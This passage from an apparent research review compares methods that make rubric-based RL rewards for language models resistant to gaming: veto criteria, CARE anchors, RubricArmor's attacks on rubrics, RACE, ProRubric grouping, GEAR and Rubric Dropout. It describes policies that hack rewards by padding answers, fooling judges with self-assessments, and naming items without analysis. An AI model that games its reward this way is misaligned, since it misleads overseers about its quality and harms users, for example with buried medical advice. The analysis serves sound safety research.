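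Developers who have seen a policy use a particular trick can write a criterion against it. Viswanathan and colleagues did this by requiring every response to address the request directly. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did it at Meta in *AdvancedIF*, for policies that follow complex instructions. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the Meta team added criteria after noticing that models produced stray material and long self-assessments that fooled the judge.

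These criteria were one of three changes. He et al. also trained a model to write rubrics, using a small set written by experts, and fine-tuned a judge on human verdicts. They then trained Llama 4 Maverick with the full method and tested it on their own benchmark of 1,645 prompts. Experts wrote the prompts and rubrics, and a response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. The score rose by 6.7 points, which is the combined effect of all three changes. Scores also improved on two public benchmarks, including IFEval, which is checked by a program. Higher benchmark scores don't show how often the policy was still gaming its reward.

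A criterion against a known trick has little effect on the score if it is one item among many in a weighted sum. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *CARE* that both He's method and an earlier one, Rubric Anchors, use something closer to a veto, so breaking such a criterion lowers the response's score by far more than the criterion's share of the weight. More fundamentally, a rubric can forbid only the tricks that someone has already discovered, and the policy may find new ones after the rubric is final.

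### Comparing very good responses

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that training depends most on how accurately a reward ranks the best responses. Early in training, a rubric only has to separate poor responses from decent ones. Later, nearly all of the policy's responses are decent. If the rubric lacks criteria that distinguish the best ones, the remaining differences in reward mostly reflect noise or loopholes, and GRPO enlarges those differences.

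The method therefore refines each rubric before training by comparing strong responses from other sources and turning the differences into criteria. *Chasing the Tail* argues that such rubrics will still work on the policy's own responses because they are designed to be insensitive to irrelevant features. But they are equally insensitive to relevant features that nobody listed, such as a false statement in an extra paragraph.

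Yang and colleagues tested the method as a baseline. They scored pairs of responses with known preferences and measured how often each rubric gave the preferred response a higher score. Average accuracy over nine test sets was 74.0% for rubrics refined this way and 70.1% for rubrics the same model wrote directly from the prompt.

Comparing good responses may not fix the imbalance between presence and absence criteria, because asking what makes an answer excellent often produces another item for the answer to include. The rubrics in Mahmoud's experiments came from RubricHub and had already been through a similar step, but 90.2% of their weight was still on presence criteria.

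### Updating criteria during training

Li and colleagues describe two methods that add criteria during training so that the rubric can cover new behaviors as they emerge. Online Rubrics, by Rezaei and colleagues, compares responses from the current policy with responses from a reference policy and turns the differences into new criteria. DR Tulu, which trains research assistants, compares all of the current policy's responses to the same prompt with one another.

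According to Li and colleagues, the weakness of both methods is that none of the responses is known to be good. If one response uses more headings than another, the model that writes criteria may turn that difference into a criterion even though it has nothing to do with quality. Both methods also only add criteria, so a badly worded one stays in the rubric. Xu and colleagues report that the length-corrected AlpacaEval score fell with Online Rubrics, which fits this concern.

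For each prompt, CARE adds a fixed response for comparison, called an anchor. GPT-4.1 writes the anchors before training, with access to the rubric. Two other frontier models check them, and Li and colleagues keep only the prompts whose anchors both models accept, about 9,000 of 10,000 candidates. At each training step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring response with the anchor. That response is the most useful one to inspect because the current rubric reinforces it most strongly.

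The judge checks each criterion that the policy's response meets to see whether the response meets it in substantially the same way as the anchor. If a criterion asks for evidence and the anchor cites a trial while the policy writes "studies show", the policy has probably found a loophole. The judge then rewrites the criterion or adds one that forbids the trick. If the judge finds no loophole, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two responses and adds or sharpens a criterion to reflect it. The policy's response can be better than the anchor, so the anchor doesn't set an upper limit.

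Criteria that forbid tricks have a veto. With $r(y, \mathcal{R})$ for the share of criteria that response $y$ meets, the reward becomes

$$r_{\mathrm{veto}}(y, \mathcal{R}) = r(y, \mathcal{R}) \prod_{c \in \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{resist}}} s_c(y)$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{resist}}$ is the set of criteria that forbid tricks and $s_c(y)$ is 1 if the response obeys criterion $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. A response that meets nine of ten criteria normally gets 0.9, but if the one it fails is a veto criterion, it gets nothing. The policy can't make up for the trick with extra content. On the other hand, a single false alarm from the judge removes all the reward from a good response.

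Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model checked the criteria and looked for loopholes. They report that their method scored highest of those they compared on Arena-Hard, InFoBench and FollowBench.

They also come closer than most to measuring reward hacking. They tracked how often Gemini 3 Pro preferred the policy's responses to GPT-4.1's on 300 separate prompts. CARE was the only method whose win rate kept improving through all 300 training steps, which suggests that its policy was doing more than gaming the rubric. The other methods included a fixed rubric, a fixed rubric with two general criteria against gaming, and Online Rubrics.

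But the test isn't fully independent of the method. GPT-4.1 wrote both the anchors that guided the repairs and the responses the policy had to beat, and Gemini 3 Pro was one of the models that had approved the training anchors. If CARE taught the policy to write more like GPT-4.1 in ways that Gemini rates highly, that would also raise this win rate. A comparison with a different model's responses, or one judged by humans, would be more convincing.

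### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang and colleagues try to find the loopholes before the policy can exploit them. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model wrote from the prompt, then alternates between attacking the rubric and repairing it.

In the attack, a model writes a response intended to meet every criterion but fail the task in some serious way, and explains the fault. The attack succeeds only if the judge gives the response full marks and a separate quality judge that doesn't see the rubric confirms that the fault is present and does real harm.

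A repair model then revises the rubric. The new version must give the flawed response less than full marks, and a reviewing model must confirm that the change catches the fault without damaging the valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. It stops early for more than half of the prompts.

On the nine test sets of response pairs, accuracy rose from 70.1% with the original rubrics to 77.1%, which was 3.1 points above *Chasing the Tail*. The full gain required the attacker to write responses with deliberate faults. In an ablation, accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault. Longer rubrics don't explain the gain, since the average rubric on one group of test sets grew only from 4.4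 criteria to 4.7.

Yang and colleagues also used the rubrics to train three Qwen models with GRPO on about 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of rubric added to the untrained model's AlpacaEval score. The first number in each pair is the ordinary gain and the second is the length-corrected gain.

| Rubric | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
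|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt | 3.3 / 2.6 | 5.2 / 1.3 | 3.1 / 1.8 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 7.1 / 7.2 | 12.3 / 3.0 | 3.9 / 2.0 |
| RubricArmor | 8.7 / 8.7 | 11.9 / 4.7 | 5.1 / 2.5 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, *Chasing the Tail* led slightly before the correction, but RubricArmor was clearly ahead after it. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking, which seems fair, since they didn't compare the training reward with an independent measure during training. The correction also removed more than half of RubricArmor's gain for that model, so attacking the rubric in advance did not stop the policy from writing longer answers. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the correction removed none of the gain from either method.

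They offer another piece of indirect evidence from HealthBench Hard, which was not used in training. Policies trained with RubricArmor improved on all five qualities that the benchmark scores, including accuracy, communication and completeness. This looks better than the pattern in Mahmoud's experiment, where completeness improved but almost everything else got worse. But Mahmoud's policy also did well on HealthBench.

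By default, one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acts as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. It can confirm only the faults it can recognise, and a mistaken complaint can become a new requirement in the rubric. The attacks also happen before training, so they can't account for behaviour that the policy develops later. Yang and colleagues see the method as a complement to updating criteria during training, not a replacement for it.

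### Training the rubric and the policy together

The most ambitious approach trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for both jobs, so the policy in effect writes its own criteria. The judge is a much smaller Qwen3 model that doesn't change during training.

Their method, RACE, addresses the problem that arises when every response in a group meets all the criteria. The rewards are then identical, every GRPO advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. An earlier method alternated between training the policy and training the rubric writer on a fixed schedule. With that method, this happened in 27% to 32% of groups for most of training and in 44% by step 1,000.

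When responses to a prompt get nearly equal rewards, RACE checks whether the responses differ. If they are nearly identical, RACE skips the prompt because the policy has nothing to learn from it. If they differ, the rubric is barely separating them, so RACE saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for training the rubric writer. When too many groups of responses have uniformly high rewards, training switches from the policy to the rubric writer, and it switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

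The reward for a new rubric depends on how it scores a saved pair. Let $m$ be the score of the response that did better under the old rubric minus the score of the other one, both under the new rubric, and let $m_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the same difference under the old rubric. The new rubric's reward is

$$S = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\mathrm{old}}|,\ 0.05)},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

where "clip" means that values outside the range from −1 to 1 move to the nearest end of it. A new rubric earns the full reward if it separates the two responses by at least as much as before, and by at least 0.05, in the same order. It gets a negative reward if it reverses the order.

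Rewarding a new rubric for keeping the old rubric's ranking is a serious weakness if the goal is to prevent reward hacking. Suppose the old rubric gave a padded answer 0.90 and a better, shorter one 0.86. A new rubric that scores the shorter answer higher gets a negative reward, while one that scores the padded answer 0.05 higher gets the maximum. If the old scores were tied, a fixed rule decides which response counts as better. Nothing outside the system checks the old ranking. Shan and Shao warn that updating rubrics and policies together risks feedback loops and criteria that drift from their original purpose, and this reward could produce both.

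Chen and colleagues report an average of 73.0 on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule and 63.5 for a conventional reward model. The benchmarks mostly have known answers, so the policy can't raise its score by pleasing a judge. For the same reason, they would not reveal padding or irrelevant material. Chen and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier reports, so the 1.7-point gap with the fixed schedule is harder to interpret. They didn't measure reward hacking independently.

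RACE reduced the share of groups with identical rewards to 24.5%. In nearly all of those groups, every response scored at least 0.8. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy has improved beyond what its rubrics can measure. But a policy that had learned to satisfy an incomplete rubric would also get high scores on every response, and the rewards alone don't show which has happened.

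The rubrics became more specific during training, which should help with vague criteria. The share that named a concrete expected value rose from 10% to 18%. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the fixed-schedule method wrote a criterion requiring "the correct maximum-area value", which leaves the judge to work out the answer. RACE's rubric specified 144 square units. The judge can check that easily, but if the model writes the wrong value into the criterion, training will reward the policy for repeating the mistake.

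## Combining the verdicts into one reward

In the fever example, response B leaves out the advice on urgent care but still ties with response A, because the points are added together and B makes up the loss on easier criteria. This happens even though the rubric includes that advice and the judge made no mistakes.

This effect is known as compensation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a weighted sum as treating all gains as "mutually compensatory". A rubric of thirty criteria usually contains many easy ones, so a policy can make up for missing a hard criterion by meeting easy ones.

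### Higher scores, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the effect of compensation in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts using GRPO and a weighted-sum reward, with three random seeds. They then scored the policy on HealthBench in two ways, using criteria that were not part of the training rewards. Rubric coverage is the usual HealthBench score. Appropriateness uses a separate set of criteria, agreed on by physicians, to judge whether a response makes the right decision for the user, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

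Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of that drop came early. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of the 300 steps. Appropriateness for the larger Qwen3-8B fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both scores. Its verdicts match physicians' labels almost as well as the average physician's do (a balanced F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65), but it does worse on complex responses (0.45, compared with 0.57). That is a concern because the trained policy's answers were nearly four times as long as the untrained model's. However, when they saw no rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of decided comparisons respectively.

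One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt. One criterion requires a suitably urgent referral that isn't lost in other text, and the other requires the response to ask for missing details or cover the likely scenarios.

The researchers also found signs of the problem before any training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts, edited them to resemble what trained policies do, and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A paraphrase with the same meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the last two edits made no clear difference. An answer could therefore drop its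 most important advice, name one more item and gain about six points.

This test needs only a judge and some sample answers, so a developer could run it on any rubric before paying for training. It shows which changes to an answer raise the reward, but not whether the policy will learn to make them.

### Grouping criteria that belong together

The method proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, divides a rubric into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only when the response meets every criterion in it. This is conjunctive grouping. Let $g_k$ be the product of the verdicts on the criteria in group $k$. Each verdict is 1 if the response complies and 0 if it doesn't, so $g_k$ is 1 only if the whole group holds. With $W_k$ for the total weight of the group's criteria and $K$ for the number of groups, the reward is

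$$R_{\mathrm{grouped}} = \frac{W_1 g_1 + \dots + W_K g_K}{W_1 + \dots + W_K}$$

In the fever example, suppose one group contains urgent care and avoiding aspirin (1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9) and the other contains age and fluids (0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0).

| Response | Urgent care and no aspirin (1.9) | Age and fluids (1.0) | Weighted-sum reward | Grouped reward | New GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | – | 0.655 | 0.655 | +0.42 |
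| B | – | met | 0.655 | 0.345 | −0.42 |
| C | met | met | 1.000 | 1.000 | +1.35 |
| D | – | – | 0.310 | 0 | −1.35 |

A now beats B, because avoiding aspirin earns B nothing without the urgent-care advice.

However, the result depends on how the criteria are grouped. A baby's age partly determines how urgent a fever is, so a doctor might reasonably group the age and urgency criteria and leave the aspirin and fluids criteria together. A would then fail both groups and score 0, while B would score 1.2 out of 2.9, or 0.414. Training would favour B, which leaves out the urgent advice.

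Grouping also changes how much the policy gains by improving on one criterion. If $p_i$ is the probability that a response complies with criterion $i$, and compliance with each criterion is independent of the others, the expected reward changes with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{W_k}{W_1 + \dots + W_K} \times P_{\mathrm{rest}}$$

Here $k$ is the criterion's group, and $P_{\mathrm{rest}}$ is the chance that all the other criteria in the group are met, calculated as the product of their probabilities. A criterion is therefore worth more when the policy usually meets the others in its group.

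For example, suppose the policy avoids aspirin 95% of the time but gives the urgent-care advice only 30% of the time. Under the weighted sum, one more percentage point on either criterion adds about 0.003 to the expected reward. With the first grouping, a point on urgent care adds 0.0062 and a point on aspirin adds 0.0020, so improving the weaker criterion now raises the reward about three times as much.

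In a large group, this incentive can almost disappear. If a group has eight criteria and the policy meets each 80% of the time, the other seven all hold only 21% of the time, so failing a decisive criterion lowers the average reward very little. This may explain why deleting the key advice still lowered the reward by only 0.8 points when the researchers grouped the criteria without rewording them. The same grouping removed the reward for naming an item, though, which went from +7.3 to −0.3.

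### Failure clauses and the judge's role

Grouping can't penalise faults the criteria don't mention, so ProRubric adds a failure clause to each group. This sentence describes a fault that loses the group's credit no matter what else the response contains. For one training prompt, from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria become four groups. The group about recognising an emergency fails if the response treats the situation as non-urgent. In the experiment on edited answers, recommending a needless test lowered the full method's reward by 5.8 points, and deleting the key advice lowered it by 2.2.

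DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the groups once, before training. It also rewrites each group's criteria as a short description that a judge can apply only by reading the whole response. The training judge returns one verdict per description, so training doesn't multiply separate verdicts, although the formula does.

This relies on the judge noticing when one part of a long requirement is missing, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges fail most often at that task. Collecting a verdict on each criterion and multiplying them would avoid this problem, but a single wrong rejection would then fail the whole response. If the judge wrongly rejects a met criterion 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, a response that meets all eight criteria in a group would pass only 66% of the time.

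### Changing only the aggregation

To test whether the weighted sum caused the problem, the researchers trained more policies, changing one thing at a time. The table gives averages over three seeds, except for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
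| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped verbatim | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, whole-rubric scoring | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Verbatim grouping, which keeps the wording of every criterion, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. Its three seeds varied widely, from 31.9 to 38.8, but the worst still scored higher than the best weighted-sum run (28.4). Whole-rubric scoring recovered 10.7 points, nearly 40% of the loss.

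Halving the limit on response length made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. The test shows that length alone can't explain the advantage of grouping, because the grouped policies wrote longer answers and still scored higher. Length could still be harmful, since even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

Every trained policy in the table remains far below the untrained model's 54.1. The full method still adds up the groups, so a response can make up for a failed group with the others, and adding material can still raise the reward. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the full method's policy to the untrained model in 67% of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

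The table also gives little reason to prefer the full method to asking for one score. Whole-rubric scoring matched it at 4B, did slightly better at 8B (47.6 to 45.8), and needs no groups. Strictness doesn't seem to matter much either. Giving partial credit for each group produced 36.3, and the researchers say they aren't claiming that all-or-nothing credit is better. Removing the failure clauses lowered the average by 2.3 points, but by only 0.9 in one seed.

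Putting the whole rubric in a single group also gave 36.9, but the rewards within nearly two thirds of the GRPO groups were then identical, so those groups gave the policy no training signal. Coverage was lower, at 33.5.

A KL penalty brought appropriateness closer to its starting level but reduced coverage somewhat. With a moderate penalty, the full method scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. The weighted sum needed a penalty four times as strong to reach 49.3 for appropriateness, and its coverage was only 28.4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* says the weighted-sum policy recovers only because it stops learning. That is mostly fair, since the policy kept only about a third of its original gain in coverage. The moderate penalty still looks like a useful addition to grouping.

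### Fine-tuning on the same data

In medicine, supervised fine-tuning did much better than any of these rewards. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 26,162 responses released with RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six candidates. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score was 35.1, about the same as the full method's.

Choosing responses by rubric score therefore doesn't have to make a model worse. One possible reason is that picking the best of six responses optimises the score much less than hundreds of training steps do, as in the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. Another is that the model learned from ready-made responses instead of searching for high-scoring ones itself. We can't tell these explanations apart from this comparison, which also isn't perfectly matched because the fine-tuning data covered writing, dialogue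 and science as well as medicine.

Fine-tuning also lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science benchmark, by 5.1 points for the 4B model and 12.0 points for the 8B model. Reinforcement learning on the science rubrics raised scores on that benchmark at both sizes.

### Science, dialogue and writing

To compare results across subjects, the researchers scored responses on four general criteria, which test whether a response answers the request first, fits the user's situation, avoids unnecessary material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how much this score changed from the untrained model.

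| Subject | Weighted sum | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, much as in medicine, changing only the aggregation recovered most of the loss. In science, verbatim grouping and whole-rubric scoring each recovered at most 3.2 points, while the full method recovered 7.5. The science criteria often require something substantial, such as a derivation, so just naming an item doesn't satisfy them. In the test on edited answers, naming an item lowered the science reward by 0.8 points. Adding correct but unrequested material raised it by 10.8, so a science policy could still gain by writing more.

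Judges also disagreed about whether the science answers had become worse. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it decided. The answers had become more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have weighed completeness and focus differently.

Writing improved under every reward, and both judges preferred the trained policy almost every time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why. Greater length may make a story better, but it makes the advice in a medical answer harder to find. The rubrics also differ, with an average of 7.5 criteria for science prompts and 27 to 32 for the others. Four subjects are too few to separate the effects of task and rubric.

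### Bad arithmetic or missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed a similar reversal on rubrics that omit important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum instead. Its best evidence is that verbatim grouping improved appropriateness without adding any requirements.

Whole-rubric scoring is weaker evidence for this view because a judge that gives one overall rating can penalize faults that no criterion mentions. This judge apparently did so in the experiment on edited answers, where adding a needless test lowered the whole-rubric rating by 4.5 points, although the medical rubrics contained no criterion against it. Some of the benefit of whole-rubric scoring may therefore come from the judge penalizing faults the rubric omits, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation.

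Another experiment in the same paper supports their explanation more directly. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with verbatim grouping. Appropriateness reached 43.1 when they added the criterion to the full method and 44.1 when they added it to whole-rubric scoring. Adding the criterion didn't reduce coverage.

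The researchers leave the added criterion out of their method because it had a large weight, between a sixth and a third of the new total, and asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. It was also crude. The training judge marked it unmet in 54% of the untrained model's answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro found about half of a sample of those verdicts unjustified.

Both explanations appear to be partly right. Grouping and the extra criterion each recover about 30% of the loss, and together they recover about 60%. The remaining loss could come from still adding the groups together, from qualities the rubric omits, or from the judge's mistakes. Before training, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the training judge's family passed the policy's answer but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. After training, this happened on nearly half of the criteria.

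### Essential criteria and prerequisites

A simpler way to prevent compensation is to label the most important criteria essential. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. If urgent care is the essential criterion in the fever example, A keeps its 0.655 while B and D get 0. This rule doesn't require anyone to choose groups, but it gives B no credit for the useful things it does, and it is as sensitive to a single wrong verdict as CARE's veto.

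*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to behave safely, groups criteria into dimensions and gives a dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks one of its non-negotiable rules. The other dimensions still count, so high scores on them can partly offset the penalty.

How much a criterion should count sometimes depends on whether another one holds. Citing evidence deserves less credit when the facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only if the response gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents these dependencies as a graph for each prompt. A language model draws the graph before training, with an arrow from each criterion to any that depend on it.

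Their method, GEAR, discounts a criterion when the ones it depends on are probably unmet. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, from 0 to 1, the adjusted score is

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(i)$ is the set of criteria that $i$ depends on and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of the credit that survives if criterion $j$ fails. Lv and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the criterion applies only if the other holds. The reward is then the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

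Suppose the judge gives a response 0.9 for citing evidence but 0.1 for getting the facts right. If correct facts are a strong prerequisite, the evidence score falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. If they are a weak prerequisite, it falls only to 0.58.

Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO and compared GEAR with a weighted sum and with hard gating. Hard gating uses the same graph as GEAR but removes all credit when a prerequisite fails. The scores are averages over benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, with three training runs each.

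| Policy | Weighted sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the weighted sum on every benchmark, probably because of judge errors. This is evidence against all-or-nothing rules. In 300 human-labelled cases, hard gating kept only 23% of the credit that responses deserved when a prerequisite was met, while GEAR kept 65%. However, verbatim grouping in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* beat the weighted sum on both coverage and appropriateness, so the two papers' results on all-or-nothing rules conflict. One difference is that a mistaken verdict in a graph can cancel the credit for several dependent criteria, which may have dependents of their own, whereas a failed group affects only its own weight.

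The graph's structure also matters. Rewiring the arrows at random lowered the Qwen policy's HealthBench score from 62.9 to 55.8, just below the weighted sum's 56.7. Two people checked 180 arrows and judged 92% of them valid, but they did not look for missing arrows.

Rewriting the criteria is a simpler alternative to GEAR. Lv and colleagues kept the weighted sum but wrote each condition into the criterion that depended on it, as in "cites evidence, provided the facts are correct". Averaged over both policies, the rewritten rubrics scored 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original rubrics and 73.3 for GEAR, so rewriting gave more than half of GEAR's improvement.

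People also preferred the GEAR policy's responses to the weighted-sum policy's in 73% of decided comparisons. But they were judging how well the responses fitted the rubric, and the benchmarks also score responses against rubrics. Lv and colleagues did not test their policies on held-out criteria like the physicians', and they acknowledge that GEAR can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric.

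### Changing the weights

A developer could give more weight to a decisive criterion that counts for too little. In the fever example, raising the weight of urgent care from 1.0 to 3.0 gives A a score of 0.80 and B 0.39. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate ones, and penalised needless tests, but the reweighted policy scored 25.3 for appropriateness, slightly below the original 26.0.

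Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the ordinary ones would still have carried about 60% of the total, enough to make up for a missed critical one. A much larger weight on the critical criteria might work better, but it would make the reward depend heavily on a few of the judge's verdicts.

Weights can also be misleading when the judge gives graded scores instead of a yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study scores based on how much more probability the judge gives to "Yes" than to "No". They write the score on criterion $k$ as

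$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $Y_k$ is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, $a_k$ is the average score when it doesn't, $\Delta_k$ is the average increase when it does, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the remaining error. If $\Delta_k$ is 20 for a criterion the judge finds clear and 4 for a vague one, the clear criterion has five times as much influence on the reward, even with equal weights.

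Fan and colleagues corrected this by using true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same average increase, but the rankings got worse. On one dataset, the share of response groups that a Mistral judge's scores ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This is partly because dividing by a small $\Delta_k$ magnifies the error on the criteria where the judge is least sure. Their own method instead limits how far any one criterion can separate two responses.

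They count a ranking as correct when the response that meets more criteria scores higher. By that standard B should beat A, because it meets three criteria and A meets two. Adding more accurately doesn't help if the correct total is higher for A.

### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric and its weights unchanged but ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step. A policy that has learned a trick for satisfying one criterion then gets no reward for it whenever that criterion is ignored.

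The paper first reports results without dropout, from training Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to HealthBench Hard. Both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72. The score of a science policy, tested on ResearchQA questions that weren't in its training data, fell much further, dropping about 22 points from its peak of 67.5 by step 600. By then its responses were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in training every one reached the length limit.

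With dropout, all the responses to a prompt must be scored on the same remaining criteria. If each response had its own random selection, B in the fever example might be scored without the urgent-care criterion and get 1.0, while A was scored without the aspirin criterion and got 0.5. GRPO would then reinforce B because of the random selection. To avoid this, the method makes one selection for each group of responses and a new one at the next step.

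Dropout doesn't remove compensation. Let $u_i$ be response $i$'s total weighted score minus the group's average, and $\delta_{k,i}$ its verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability $f$, the result $u_i(m)$ under a random selection $m$ has

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(m)] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i(m)] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

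A and B both start with $u_i = 0$, so they still tie on average. B scores higher in the steps that drop urgent care, A scores higher in the steps that drop age or fluids, and these differences cancel out. The calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also varies with the selection.

Dropout adds noise, mostly for responses whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. At 50% dropout, a lead of 1.0 has a variance of 0.25 if it comes from a single criterion and 0.025 if it is spread evenly over ten. Training may therefore reinforce a trick for one criterion less reliably than a broad improvement. *Rubric Dropout* presents this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

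Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. One RubricHub rubric, for a question about rolling a die, has three criteria that reward calculating a probability and reaching the answer of one half. Dropping each of three copies of a requirement independently with probability 50% removes all three only 12.5% (0.5³) of the time. Otherwise, at least one copy still rewards the same behaviour. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time.

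The table shows the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies with independent dropout. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Share dropped | HealthBench Hard, peak | HealthBench Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

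Dropout hardly changed the peak scores but reduced the later decline. The training judge also over-credited fewer criteria. On ResearchQA, dropping half of the criteria reduced the over-credited share from 37.3% to 29.5%. Dropping 60% on the medical prompts gave a late score of 27.7, below the run without dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what makes a good answer.

POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ, did worse still. In the medical comparison, it had a late score of 27.0 and the highest rate of over-crediting. The criteria it weights more heavily may be the ones that the policy is learning to game. The comparison used a simplified version of POW3R, without its smoothing over time, so the original might do better.

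Most of these results come from a single run per setting, so small differences may be due to chance. In the one repeated setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, two runs with independent dropout had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, a larger difference than the two-point medical gain at 8B. The researchers report that block dropout beat independent dropout by 2.8 points in this setting, but they compared only the later run of each kind. In the earlier pair, block dropout was 1.1 points behind. The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is less likely to be due to chance, and it persisted when the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data.

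Dropout leaves the rubric as written, so any defects in the criteria remain, as *RubricArmor* points out. The policies also kept getting worse after their peaks. On ResearchQA, the policy trained with 50% dropout still lost 16.4 points by step 600. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak, near step 200, would have given a score of 67.5, ten points more than dropout's late average. But the training judge's score was still rising then, so it gave no sign that training should stop.

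## Detecting gaming during training

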